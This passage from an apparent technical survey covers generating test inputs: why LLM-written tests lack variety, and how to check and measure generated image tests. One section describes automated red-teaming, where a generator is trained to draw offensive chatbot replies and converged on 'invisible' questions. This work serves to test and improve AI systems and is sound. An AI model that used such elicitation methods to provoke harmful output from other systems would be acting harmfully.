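On five document collections, CoverSynth scored between 0.77 and 0.91 on this measure. People wrote the comparison sets for three of the collections, and another generator produced them for the other two. These sets scored between 0.35 and 0.70 and had no questions in 31 to 59 per cent of the clusters. CoverSynth had questions in every cluster for three collections, but missed 2 per cent of the clusters in the fourth and 18 per cent in the fifth.

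The broader questions revealed differences that the older ones had not. On RepLiQA, a collection of invented documents, all twelve search systems found every required document for 91 per cent of the human-written questions, but for only 12 per cent of CoverSynth's. The unanswerable questions also showed that the systems were poor at noticing when a request was ambiguous or lacked necessary information. The other generator's question sets could not have shown this because they contained only answerable questions.

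Some of the gap on RepLiQA may come from the scoring. When Sharma and colleagues removed one piece of evidence at a time, a strong model still answered correctly about half the time. So a search system could fail a question for missing a document it did not need. A harder test is also not necessarily closer to real use, and nobody compared the generated questions with what employees ask.

The comparison also gave CoverSynth an advantage over sets written for other purposes, because CoverSynth was designed to balance the same question types and search structures that the measure counts. The team used CoverSynth's own list of users to compare how well each set represented different users. In a collection of legal documents, only 76 per cent of the documents belonged to a cluster with at least five CoverSynth questions, compared with 99 per cent for the other generator.

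### Why language models write narrow tests

A tester who asks a model for a hundred customer complaints without specifying anything else will probably get a hundred similar ones. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reports this problem in a test of email assistants. To learn how the style of a request affects the result, the testers had a model rewrite each request in a different style. The model kept using one stock opening, so the test would have measured the effect of a single phrase.

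Preference training, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer, causes much of the lack of variety in generated text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, each pair with equal scores for correctness, and calculated how probable each answer was under a *base model*, a language model without preference training. The more probable answer tended to score higher for helpfulness. This may not be mere bias, since familiar wording may also be clearer, but training on such ratings reduces variety either way.

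Zhang and colleagues explain mode collapse by modelling the reward for an answer as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Training maximises this reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where the developers choose β. The optimal model gives equally good answers probabilities proportional to their base probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β, which concentrates probability on the answers that were already most likely.

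If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, for example, the power is 3. Suppose a base model writes 60 per cent polite complaints, 30 per cent angry ones and 10 per cent rambling ones, all equally good. After preference training, the shares are about 89, 11 and 0.4 per cent. Training can therefore turn an uncommon kind of input, such as the rambling complaints, into missed mass.

Other research points to this stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which training on example answers preserved variety and a form of preference training reduced it. After the preference training, for between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in a well-known test, the model's answers to the same question all meant the same thing. The paper also cites researchers who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later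 training data, so such tendencies can have quite specific causes.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, instead of collapsing, give answers that vary more than the data they are supposed to imitate. Whether this happens depends on the model and the dataset. Too much variety also distorts a test, since it gives rare inputs too much weight.

Asking a model to choose at random does not help much. The presentation *SimpleStrat* describes a model that played "rock" in 99 of 100 games of rock, paper, scissors. When *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to pick evenly among options, over 94 per cent of calls gave the same one, although the models could describe the right distribution. In some cases, no available setting of temperature, which controls how random the output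 is, could overcome the preference. A tester should therefore choose the customer's age, mood and language with an ordinary random number generator and give them to the model. *SimpleStrat* similarly divides the possible answers into groups and samples from each, and reports up to five times better coverage on questions with many correct answers.

### How alike different models are

If different models tended to produce different outputs, a tester could use several to cover inputs that any one of them would miss. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Artificial Hivemind*, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as a request for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. They studied more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, collecting 50 answers per request from each. They measured the similarity of the answers'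 embeddings, where 1 means identical.

When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models still had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced the same motto word for word, and models from different companies shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not give real variety if their training overlaps.

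Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures are hard to interpret. The original study compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. (The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that this comparison is only a reference for the scale.) Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

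The models repeat themselves, but less than the first figures suggest. The original study described two main groups of metaphors for time, rivers and weavers, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant idea, the river, and many rare ones. The river appeared in 90 per cent of the original study's answers that they re-examined, and in 80 per cent of the answers they collected from 15 newer models.

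They also point out that nobody has measured how varied people's answers would be, and people have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus. For a tester, the comparison with people's answers matters more than the similarity score. If 80 per cent of real users would write the same thing, a generator that also writes it is accurate. The risk lies in the other 20 per cent, and a tester can learn very little about them from an average similarity score.

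The finding also matters for removing near-duplicates. A tester who discards one text from every pair with a similarity above 0.8 could throw out many tests that contain different ideas. A safer method is to have a model or a person judge whether two tests check the same thing, at least for pairs close to the threshold.

### Asking for more variety

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt to use *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. The user can also ask for only answers with a probability below, say, 10 per cent. If a model always gives its most typical response, asking for one joke produces the most typical joke, but asking for a distribution of jokes produces the most typical distribution, which may be close to what the base model learned.

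In creative writing, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. More capable models benefited more. Zhang and colleagues also asked models to name an American state. Direct prompts mostly produced California and Texas, but the probabilities a model stated were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. A tester shouldn't use these probabilities to weight the results, because web text frequencies are not the frequencies in any particular product.

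Testers have already used the method. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used it to write tasks for agents that operate a computer, and the tasks were more varied than those the same models wrote separately. *Lost in the Request* had its model write six versions of each request, each framed differently, and kept the one whose opening words had come up least often so far.

Part of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling worked better than requesting a plain list. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, got more variety without asking for probabilities, by requesting all the answers in one prompt rather than one or two at a time. Testers can't extend the list indefinitely, because quality drops when it gets too long.

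These methods may also vary the wording of answers more than the ideas in them. An earlier study, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that simple changes to prompts and sampling were not enough to diversify the book reviews and code that models wrote. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. The answers' embeddings became much more varied, and the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A set of tests with varied wording may therefore still check only a few things, so a tester should also count the kinds of situation it covers.

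Another option is to generate tests with the base model. Its output varies more, but it follows instructions less reliably, so the tester has to discard more of what it generates. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a compromise that restores the original weights in some layers of a trained model. On questions with many correct answers, this increased variety while most answers stayed correct. Combining it with verbalized sampling worked better than verbalized sampling alone. The method requires access to the model's weights, which is unavailable for most of the strongest models.

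### Real examples and several generators

Real examples can correct a generator whose outputs have the wrong proportions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training a model on data from the target brings its variety closer to the real level, whether it started too low or too high. Test generators trained on real prompts use the same approach. A tester who doesn't train the generator can instead put a few real examples in its prompt, but the model may then copy them too closely. In Bloom's test of whether models favour their own work, one example made the behaviour appear more often, while further examples of the same kind added little. Without any examples, the ideation model produced a different and equally valid kind of scenario.

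Drawing a new random handful of examples for each generated input would be better. Perez and colleagues sampled five questions at a time from a first batch, favoring those that had drawn offensive replies from the chatbot under test. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the first batch and were about as varied.

The examples also have to be written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the data. A tester who buys examples this way might give a generator text with the habits that the examples were meant to correct.

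The evidence for using several generators is mixed. Liu and colleagues compared 18 open models on requests with many valid answers. They scored each set of 50 answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a share of the best possible total. On requests from real conversations, the best single model scored 23.8 per cent. Taking half the answers from each of the two best models raised the score only to 25.6 per cent. On a hand-picked set of requests, mixing lowered the score from 47.0 to 45.6 per cent.

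Choosing the best model for each request was much more effective. Perfect choices would score 33.0 and 59.6 per cent. A program trained to predict the best model scored 26.3 per cent on the real requests, so most of that gain has not yet been achieved. Choosing at random for each request scored 18.1 per cent, worse than using the single best model for every request.

These scores reward quality as well as variety, so they may understate how much mixing helps a tester. A clumsy message from a weak model can be a useful test, since real customers write clumsily too. The gap in Bloom's questions about culture shows the limit of this approach. Mixing user simulators raises the same issue for whole conversations.

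### Rewarding new failures

Tests are hardest to keep varied when the generator learns from the ones that succeed. Perez and colleagues showed this when they tested a chatbot for offensive replies. They first gave a base model the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million questions. About 3.7 per cent of these (18,444) drew offensive replies. They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The share rose to over 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the generator had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which often drew an offensive reply.

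Counting failures alone would make the trained generator look more than ten times as good. But a thousand versions of the question about invisibility mostly reveal one fault, so developers learn little from the repeats. Perez and colleagues reduced the repetition by penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied, and as likely to draw an offensive reply, as those written by people paid to provoke the chatbot.

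*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) added a reward for novelty, so that the generator gains less from repeating prompts it has already tried. The study measured variety only among prompts that drew sufficiently toxic replies, so a generator could not score well with varied but harmless prompts. These successful prompts were more varied than those from the methods of Perez and colleagues. A reward based on the text can still encourage new wording rather than new faults, as the experiment with metaphors suggests.

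Testers can also search over topics. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, noticed that GPT-4 tended to propose well-known subjects when they asked it to write exams for other models. They gave GPT-4 Wikipedia articles to work from and, after each round, a model's results on each topic, so that it could look for harder topics. This revealed unexpected weaknesses. For example, Gemini Pro was among the strongest models on existing history tests but did worse than some much smaller models on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

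To keep the search away from trivia, Li and colleagues accepted only topics that counted as important, for example because enough people had viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages. This is sensible for an exam, but a tester looking for rare failures would need to relax the rule, because popularity filters remove unusual inputs first.

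## Checking that generated inputs are valid

When testers reward a generator for causing failures, some of the failures it finds don't reveal a fault in the system being tested. The input may have no right answer, or a different one from what the tester assumed. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in image classifiers, because anyone can tell what a generated picture shows.

### Searching a latent space for errors

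Kang and colleagues' tool, Sinvad, uses a genetic algorithm to search for images that a classifier gets wrong. It starts from a real image that the classifier labels correctly, such as a handwritten 4, and encodes it as a list of numbers. It adds random noise to this list to make many new lists, decodes them into images and runs the images through the classifier. An image that the classifier still labels as a 4 gets the worst possible score. Any other image scores better the closer its list is to the original. Sinvad keeps the best lists, joins the first part of one to the last part of another, adds a little more noise and repeats. The result is roughly the smallest change to the original list that changes the classifier's label.

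Another method, Feature Perturbations, does not need the real picture. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) use a GAN to generate a new image of a given class, so they already know its label. The GAN builds the image through 18 layers, and the early ones tend to control large features such as an object's shape and position. The method repeatedly makes small changes to the outputs of the first six layers, in the direction that most reduces the classifier's confidence in its answer, until the answer changes. A limit on the total change should keep the image in its class.

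Both methods can reveal faults that ordinary tests miss. Dunn and colleagues planted faults like those biased training data can cause, such as telling castles from palaces by the clouds in the sky. Their method detected planted faults that existing methods could not. Kang and colleagues swapped the labels of some 0s and 1s in a classifier's training data. As they swapped more labels, their search turned 0s into apparent 1s more easily, and this happened well before the error rate on the ordinary test set rose much.

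But neither search can check whether the new image still has its old label. If any answer except "4" counts as a success, the search can succeed by making a 4 that the classifier misreads, but also by turning the 4 into a 9 or a squiggle that isn't a digit. Sinvad's score favours images near the border between two classes, and one of the examples Kang and colleagues print could be either a 4 or a 9.

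The drift probably gets worse as classifiers improve, because genuine errors become harder to find while squiggles stay just as easy to make. Riccio and Tonella found in earlier work that images causing apparent errors were more likely to be invalid when the classifier under test was good. The latent space also contributes, because the generator learned to decode the lists that correspond to its training images, and a list from a gap between them may decode into a mixture of unrelated parts.

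### Validity, realism and label preservation

Ordinary software often checks its own inputs. For example, a square root function can reject a negative number. But an image classifier accepts any picture of the right size, and one trained only to classify animals will label a picture of a car as an animal. The tester therefore has to check that the generated inputs are valid.

*Label preservation* means that the label the tester assumed for a generated input is still correct. Validity is a separate property, which only requires that a person can confidently give the input some label from the domain. Realism is fidelity as a person judges it by eye. Suppose a search turns a photograph of a pizza into a convincing photograph of a fruit tart. The result is valid and realistic but has lost its label, so a classifier that answers "tart" is right. A cartoon of a pizza is valid and keeps its label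 but is not realistic. A brown smear is not valid, so label preservation does not apply to it.

Riccio and Tonella would count the cartoon as valid, but *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* says such an image is arguably not a valid test, even if people can recognise the object. It is more useful for a tester to ask whether the system could plausibly receive the input. For example, people upload cartoons to a photo-sorting app, but a camera above a pizza oven will never record one.

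Many studies don't check whether each image is valid. According to Guo and colleagues, some report the average pixel distance between original and generated images, and some use scores such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. Others print a few examples to show that they look natural. FID can help a tester choose a generator's settings. In the HyperNet study, it tracked people's ratings of realism closely across settings, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But FID scores the collection as a whole, so it can't identify which images to discard. It would also hardly change if half the images meant to show a 5 convincingly showed a 6 instead.

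### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 images and the classifier gives an unexpected answer for 120 of them, an apparent failure rate of 12 per cent. People then check all the images and find that 160 are invalid, including 45 of the apparent errors, and that another 60 have changed class, including 30 of the apparent errors. This leaves 780 usable images and 45 genuine errors, so the true failure rate is 5.8 per cent. A developer working through the original 120 errors would have spent most of the time on the 75 that were not genuine.

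| | Images | Apparent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | 120 |
| Invalid | 160 | 45 |
| Valid, but changed class | 60 | 30 |
| Usable | 780 | 45 |

The 60 images that changed class still have a right answer, so the tester could relabel them and keep them. This would also reveal 30 errors that had counted as passes because the classifier gave the answer the tester expected, although it was no longer correct. With the new labels, the classifier is wrong on at least 75 of 840 images, or 8.9 per cent. It is better to report the relabelled images separately, because a picture that has drifted between classes is often ambiguous to people as well.

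The tester can estimate the failure rate closely without having people judge every image. Suppose people judge all 120 apparent errors and a random 100 of the 880 passes. They should find about 16 or 17 unusable images among the 100, which suggests that about 735 of the 880 are usable. With 95 per cent confidence, the estimated failure rate would then lie between about 5.3 and 6.3 per cent, after 220 judgements instead of 1,000.

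### Two automated validators

Some testers try to check validity without human judgement. The two best-known programs for this each train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images. An autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar kinds of image worse than familiar ones, so the programs treat a bad reconstruction as a sign that an image is invalid. They differ mainly in how they define a bad reconstruction.

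Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced the method now known as DAIV, short for distribution-aware input validation. It works as follows:

1. The autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it. For each pixel, it gives a range of likely values instead of a single value.
2. DAIV calculates how probable the original image is under those ranges. This is the *reconstruction fidelity*, and it is high for familiar images.
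3. The tester supplies a set of anomalies, which are images of the same size that show different things. For handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothes.
4. DAIV measures the fidelity of real digits and of clothes, tries many thresholds, and keeps the one that separates the two sets with the highest F1 score.
5. It rejects every generated image whose fidelity falls below the threshold.

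This separated digits from clothes almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.99. On house numbers, with small photographs of animals and vehicles as the anomalies, the F1 was 0.94, and DAIV wrongly rejected 2.4 per cent of the real house numbers. However, a shirt looks much less like a valid digit than a spoiled 4 does, so a threshold that separates digits from clothes may not separate digits from squiggles, which is what the tester needs.

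*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a warning system for self-driving cars that testers later adopted for checking generated images. SelfOracle needs no examples of anomalies. Its autoencoder rebuilds each image, and the *reconstruction error* is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. SelfOracle calculates this error for the training images and fits a gamma distribution, which has a long right-hand tail, to the results. This distribution suits the data because the sum of squared pixel errors approximately follows it when those errors are roughly normal.

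The tester then chooses a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary images that SelfOracle may wrongly reject. If the rate is 1 per cent, the threshold is the error that has 1 per cent of the area under the curve to its right. SelfOracle rejects any generated image with a larger error. The chosen rate holds only for images like the training images, so it doesn't determine how many invalid images SelfOracle accepts or how many unusual real ones it rejects.

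### What people saw in the same images

Riccio and Tonella were the first to compare these validators with human judgement. They ran five generators that search for images that change a classifier's answer. Each generator made 100 images from handwritten 5s and 100 from 5s in photographs of house numbers, and all but DeepJanus made 20 from pizzas. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, and DLFuzz does so by adding faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations search as described above. DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves the points that define them, which it could not do with pizzas.

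The validators accepted 84 per cent of the images. The researchers also had 220 people judge the images, with two people assigned to each image. Each person chose the class the image belonged to or said that it belonged to none. The researchers left out images on which the two people disagreed about validity.

| Generator | Handwritten digits: valid / kept label | House numbers: valid / kept label | Pizzas: valid / kept label |
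|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

The second figure in each cell is the share of valid images that kept their label. People could read 90 per cent of Sinvad's house numbers, but only 9 per cent of those were still 5s. If a tester had accepted Sinvad's results without checking them, only about one in twelve of the errors reported would have been genuine. DLFuzz did best on validity, but it only adds slight noise to existing images, and cameras rarely produce noise of that kind.

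Neither validator checks labels, so neither could have caught Sinvad's main problem. On validity, Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78 per cent of the time and call this a good match. However, a program that accepted every image would have matched the two assessors 90 per cent of the time, since they agreed on 914 images and judged 819 of these valid.

DAIV rejected 40 of the 95 images that people found invalid and 216 of the 819 valid ones. SelfOracle rejected 29 of the invalid images and 107 of the valid ones. All 29 invalid images it rejected were house numbers from DeepJanus, which draws them in black and white. SelfOracle rejected 99 of DeepJanus's 100 house numbers, including 46 that people could read, so it seems to have reacted to the missing colour rather than to whether the digit was legible.

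Real images in the digit collection have a perfectly black background, and DAIV also rejected 59 of DLFuzz's digits, apparently because of faint background noise that did not bother any human reader. But both validators accepted all 18 of the DeepXplore digits that people found unrecognisable. Some of DeepXplore's images are almost entirely white or black, which may make them easy to reconstruct.

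On the pizza images, both validators accepted everything, including Sinvad images that people said showed no real object. Riccio and Tonella explain that an autoencoder trained on a large, varied photo collection learns so many textures and edges that it can rebuild almost any picture. This is a serious limitation because most testers now want to generate detailed photographs.

### Invalid inputs that raise coverage scores

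Invalid images can also make a test look more thorough than it is. Dola and colleagues measured neuron coverage on a small digit classifier with 52 neurons. The first 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, or 69 per cent. Adding the first 100 invalid images raised this to 42, or 81 per cent. Across eight classifiers, three generators and four kinds of coverage score, the invalid images scored at least as high as the valid ones in 72 per cent of comparisons. Testers who try to maximise such a score therefore have an incentive to keep invalid images, so they should calculate it on valid images only.

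The study also found that 42 per cent of the generated tests were invalid on average, but this figure comes from DAIV and is probably too high. DAIV classed between less than 1 and 46 per cent of DLFuzz's digits as invalid, depending on the classifier under test. When Dola and colleagues replaced DAIV's autoencoder with another generative model, the new validator rejected all of DLFuzz's digits. Yet the people in Riccio and Tonella's study recognised every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed.

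Dola and colleagues also added the validator to DeepXplore's search, so that it looked for images that were misclassified but that the autoencoder scored as similar to its training data. This produced 5.6 times as many valid digits and cut the average time per valid test from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. The validator that guided the search was also used to count the valid images, so the improvement might be smaller if people judged validity instead.

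### Whether newer generators help

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model. Earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of the generator from that of the search method, so they used the same search for all three. The search keeps a population of 25 latent vectors and scores the image generated from each by the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class. A negative score indicates an apparent error and ends the search. Otherwise, the search breeds new vectors from the best ten, doubling the size of its random changes whenever it stops making progress. It also keeps each number in a vector within the range seen in the generator's training data, which early experiments showed was essential for valid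 images.

They ran the comparison on handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and larger photographs of teddy bears and pizzas. Each generator made 100 starting images per task, and the search used those that the classifier got right. Because Riccio and Tonella had found weaknesses in automated validators, the team had 364 people judge the results instead, again with two per image. The table gives the number of apparent errors from the larger of two starting step sizes, and the number that people confirmed as valid images that had kept their label.

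| Task | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photographs | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Human assessors confirmed 363 of 1,104 apparent errors, about a third. The true share may be slightly higher, because images were counted as unconfirmed when assessors disagreed about their validity. The search found an apparent error from nearly every starting image, but that rate reflects how persistent the search was, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers fail.

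The diffusion model did best on photographs, where it produced 37 usable errors on the small images, compared with the GAN's five. But it did worst on digits and house numbers. It was originally trained on colour photographs, and Maryam and colleagues suggest that it adapted poorly to small grey digits. The autoencoder instead did poorly on photographs. Only 14 of its 100 teddy bears were good enough for the classifier to recognise, so the search had few images to start from.

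Diffusion is also much slower. The model took about two seconds per image, roughly 90 times as long as the GAN that made the teddy bears and pizzas. A search that ran for the maximum 250 rounds would take more than three hours for a single starting image, although most searches ended far sooner.

Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without clearly harming validity or labels. The larger step produced more usable errors than the smaller one, 363 against 271, but they were a smaller share of the total, 33 per cent against 38 per cent, so people had to look at slightly more bad images for each good one.

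The search method seems to matter as well as the generator. In Riccio and Tonella's study, all 20 pizza images from Feature Perturbations were valid and kept their label. Maryam and colleagues used the same type of GAN with a breeding search, and people confirmed only 44 of 99 images. The classifiers and sample sizes differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that Feature Perturbations limits the total change to an image, while the breeding search limits only the range of each number.

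*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (January 2026) also restrains the search. It attaches an extra network to a diffusion model and trains that network separately for each test image. The training pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer and penalises every pixel difference from the starting image. All the resulting images changed the classifier's answer, and people judged that 79 per cent of them still showed the original object, compared with 46 and 29 per cent for two rival tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the images' realism at 0.75 on average, compared with 0.44 and 0.39 for the rival tools.

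These numbers come from only 20 raters, whose agreement was modest, and one of the rival methods could make only two of the ten kinds of object. The result is no better than the roughly 80 per cent that Dunn and colleagues reported for a GAN years earlier. They considered this high enough for revealing faults, which is reasonable if somebody looks at each failure before acting on it. But it is too low for estimating a failure rate, because the unusable fifth of the inputs can easily outnumber the genuine errors.

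### More typical images, less variety

Another way to get valid images is to keep the generator close to what it does best. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this with a method called *truncation*, which moves every latent list towards the average list:

new list = average + ψ × (old list − average)

Setting ψ to 0.6 moves every number 40 per cent closer to its average, and the images become more typical. A ψ of 1 leaves the numbers unchanged.

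The team generated images of handwritten digits, clothes, and small photographs of animals and vehicles, and mixed each image with one of another class until the classifier changed its answer. They collected 25 of these images for each setting. Two assessors decided whether each image was still a valid example of its original class, which checks both validity and label preservation. The team measured diversity as the average visual difference between pairs of accepted images.

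| ψ | Digits accepted | Diversity of digits | Photographs accepted | Diversity of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no truncation) | 11 of 25 | 0.194 | 13 of 25 | 0.424 |
| 0.8 | 16 of 25 | 0.215 | 16 of 25 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 0.152 | 17 of 25 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 17 of 25 | 0.143 | 16 of 25 | 0.338 |

Moderate truncation nearly doubled the share of acceptable digits but reduced their diversity by about a fifth. The gain for photographs was smaller and could be due to chance. The study used 25 images per setting, which is also too few to tell whether a setting of 0.6 is better than 0.5.

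The average difference between images also understates how much rarer truncation makes unusual images. Suppose one number in the list follows a normal distribution and controls how far a digit slants, and a slant is unusual if it is more than two standard deviations from the average. Without truncation, 4.6 per cent of digits have an unusual slant. With ψ at 0.6, only numbers that started more than 3.3 standard deviations from the average produce one, which is 0.09 per cent of digits. Unusual slants become about 50 times rarer, although most pairs of images still look fairly different from each other.

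Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which starts without truncation and lowers ψ for each image only as far as necessary. The assessors accepted 15 of 25 digit images, fewer than with ψ fixed at 0.6, but the accepted images were more diverse than those made without truncation. The search needed 161 starting points, compared with 504 without truncation. The adaptive version brought almost no benefit on photographs.

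### Rare inputs that a filter removes

Automated validators have the same drawback as truncation. They measure how familiar an image is, and both spoiled images and real images of rare kinds are unfamiliar. Stocco and colleagues built SelfOracle to detect unfamiliar driving conditions. They trained its autoencoder on driving in ordinary conditions, so that its reconstruction error would rise in rain, in snow and at night and the car could warn its driver. If SelfOracle were used to filter generated tests, it would discard the rain, snow and night scenes that a tester had deliberately generated.

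Discarding scenes with high reconstruction error would also remove a disproportionate share of the failures. In a driving simulator, SelfOracle used this error to predict 77 per cent of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions. Every scene was legitimate, so these were genuine failures, and a tester who discards the high-error scenes will report a failure rate that is too low.

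A low false-alarm rate does little to protect rare kinds of image. A validator with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can reject every example of a kind that makes up less than 1 per cent of the training data. In the forest camera example, where 3 per cent of pictures are snowy nights, the generator made the four kinds of picture in equal numbers, and 10,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit of 0.07 per cent on the failure rate. If a validator then removes all the snowy nights, they become missed mass and the limit rises to about 3.07 per cent, even if the remaining images all look excellent.

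How strictly to filter generated inputs depends on the purpose of the test. Someone looking for a single failure can skip the filter and inspect the failures by hand. A strict filter is a poor choice for arguing that no failures exist, because missing a kind of input does more harm than running some wasted tests. When estimating a failure rate, keeping invalid inputs and discarding valid ones both matter, and a human check of a random sample is safer than an automatic threshold.

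A validator can still save work if the tester uses it to sort images instead of deleting them. People can check the images with the worst scores first, especially those on which the system failed, and keep the ones that are merely unusual. Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on slightly noisy images as well, so that they no longer reject images for harmless noise, and adding information from people about what the images mean.

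Before relying on a validator, a tester should run it on real images of each rare kind, even if only a few dozen are available. If it rejects 40 of 50 real photographs of snowy nights, it will probably reject most good generated ones too.

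## Measuring how much of the real input space is reached

After removing the invalid inputs, a tester needs to know how much of the deployment distribution the remaining ones can reach. Testers can't determine this from the generator alone, so they usually estimate it by comparing a sample of generated inputs with a sample of real ones. Most measures for this comparison come from research on image generators, where researchers mainly wanted to find the best generator.

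### One score for two faults

The most widely used measure is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The tester calculates the average embedding μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. They do this once for the real pictures and once for the generated ones. FID is then the distance between two normal distributions with those averages and covariances:

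FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

If each picture were described by a single number, the FID would be the squared difference between the real and generated averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the number is brightness, and real pictures have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5 makes hardly any very dark or very bright pictures. A generator with the same average but a standard deviation of 1.5 makes many that are far darker or brighter than real ones. Both have an FID of 0.25, although tests using the first miss failures on very dark or very bright pictures, and tests using the second report failures on unrealistic ones.

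Real generators with similar FIDs can also differ in how much of the input space they reach. In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits, with FIDs of 32 and 29. One made realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other made poor digits that seemed to include all ten. They also tested real photographs in place of generated ones, so that they knew the fault in advance. The reference set had five kinds of object. A set with four of those kinds got a similar FID to a set with all five and one extra, although only the first set lacked a kind that was in the reference set.

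FID can also miss a fault completely. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) reports that two versions of a face generator had almost the same FID, though one made good faces with limited variety and nearly all of the other's faces were of low quality. A different generator had a good FID on lemons and broccoli even though it missed much of their variety. Pictures of lemons don't vary much, so losing most of that variation changes the covariance very little.

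### Precision and recall

Sajjadi and colleagues replaced the single score with two. *Precision* is the share of generated inputs that are realistic, and *recall* is the share of real inputs that the generator could have made. To define them exactly, they split both distributions into a part they share and a remainder:

real = β × shared + (1 − β) × missed

generated = α × shared + (1 − α) × surplus

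If such a split exists, the generator has precision α at recall β. More than one split is usually possible, so the result is a curve of precision against recall.

The forest camera's pictures are 60 per cent clear days, 30 per cent clear nights and 10 per cent snow. Suppose a generator makes 60 per cent clear days, 20 per cent clear nights and 20 per cent meaningless smears. Its recall is at most 90 per cent and its precision at most 80 per cent, but it can't reach both limits at once. For a recall of 90 per cent, the shared part must have two days for every night, as the real pictures do. Only 60 of every 100 generated pictures fit that pattern (40 days and 20 nights), so precision at that point is 60 per cent. If the shared part instead has the generator's mix of days and nights, precision and recall are both 80 per cent.

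The highest recall on the curve is the generator's coverage of the deployment distribution. An input counts as covered if the generator can produce it, however rarely.

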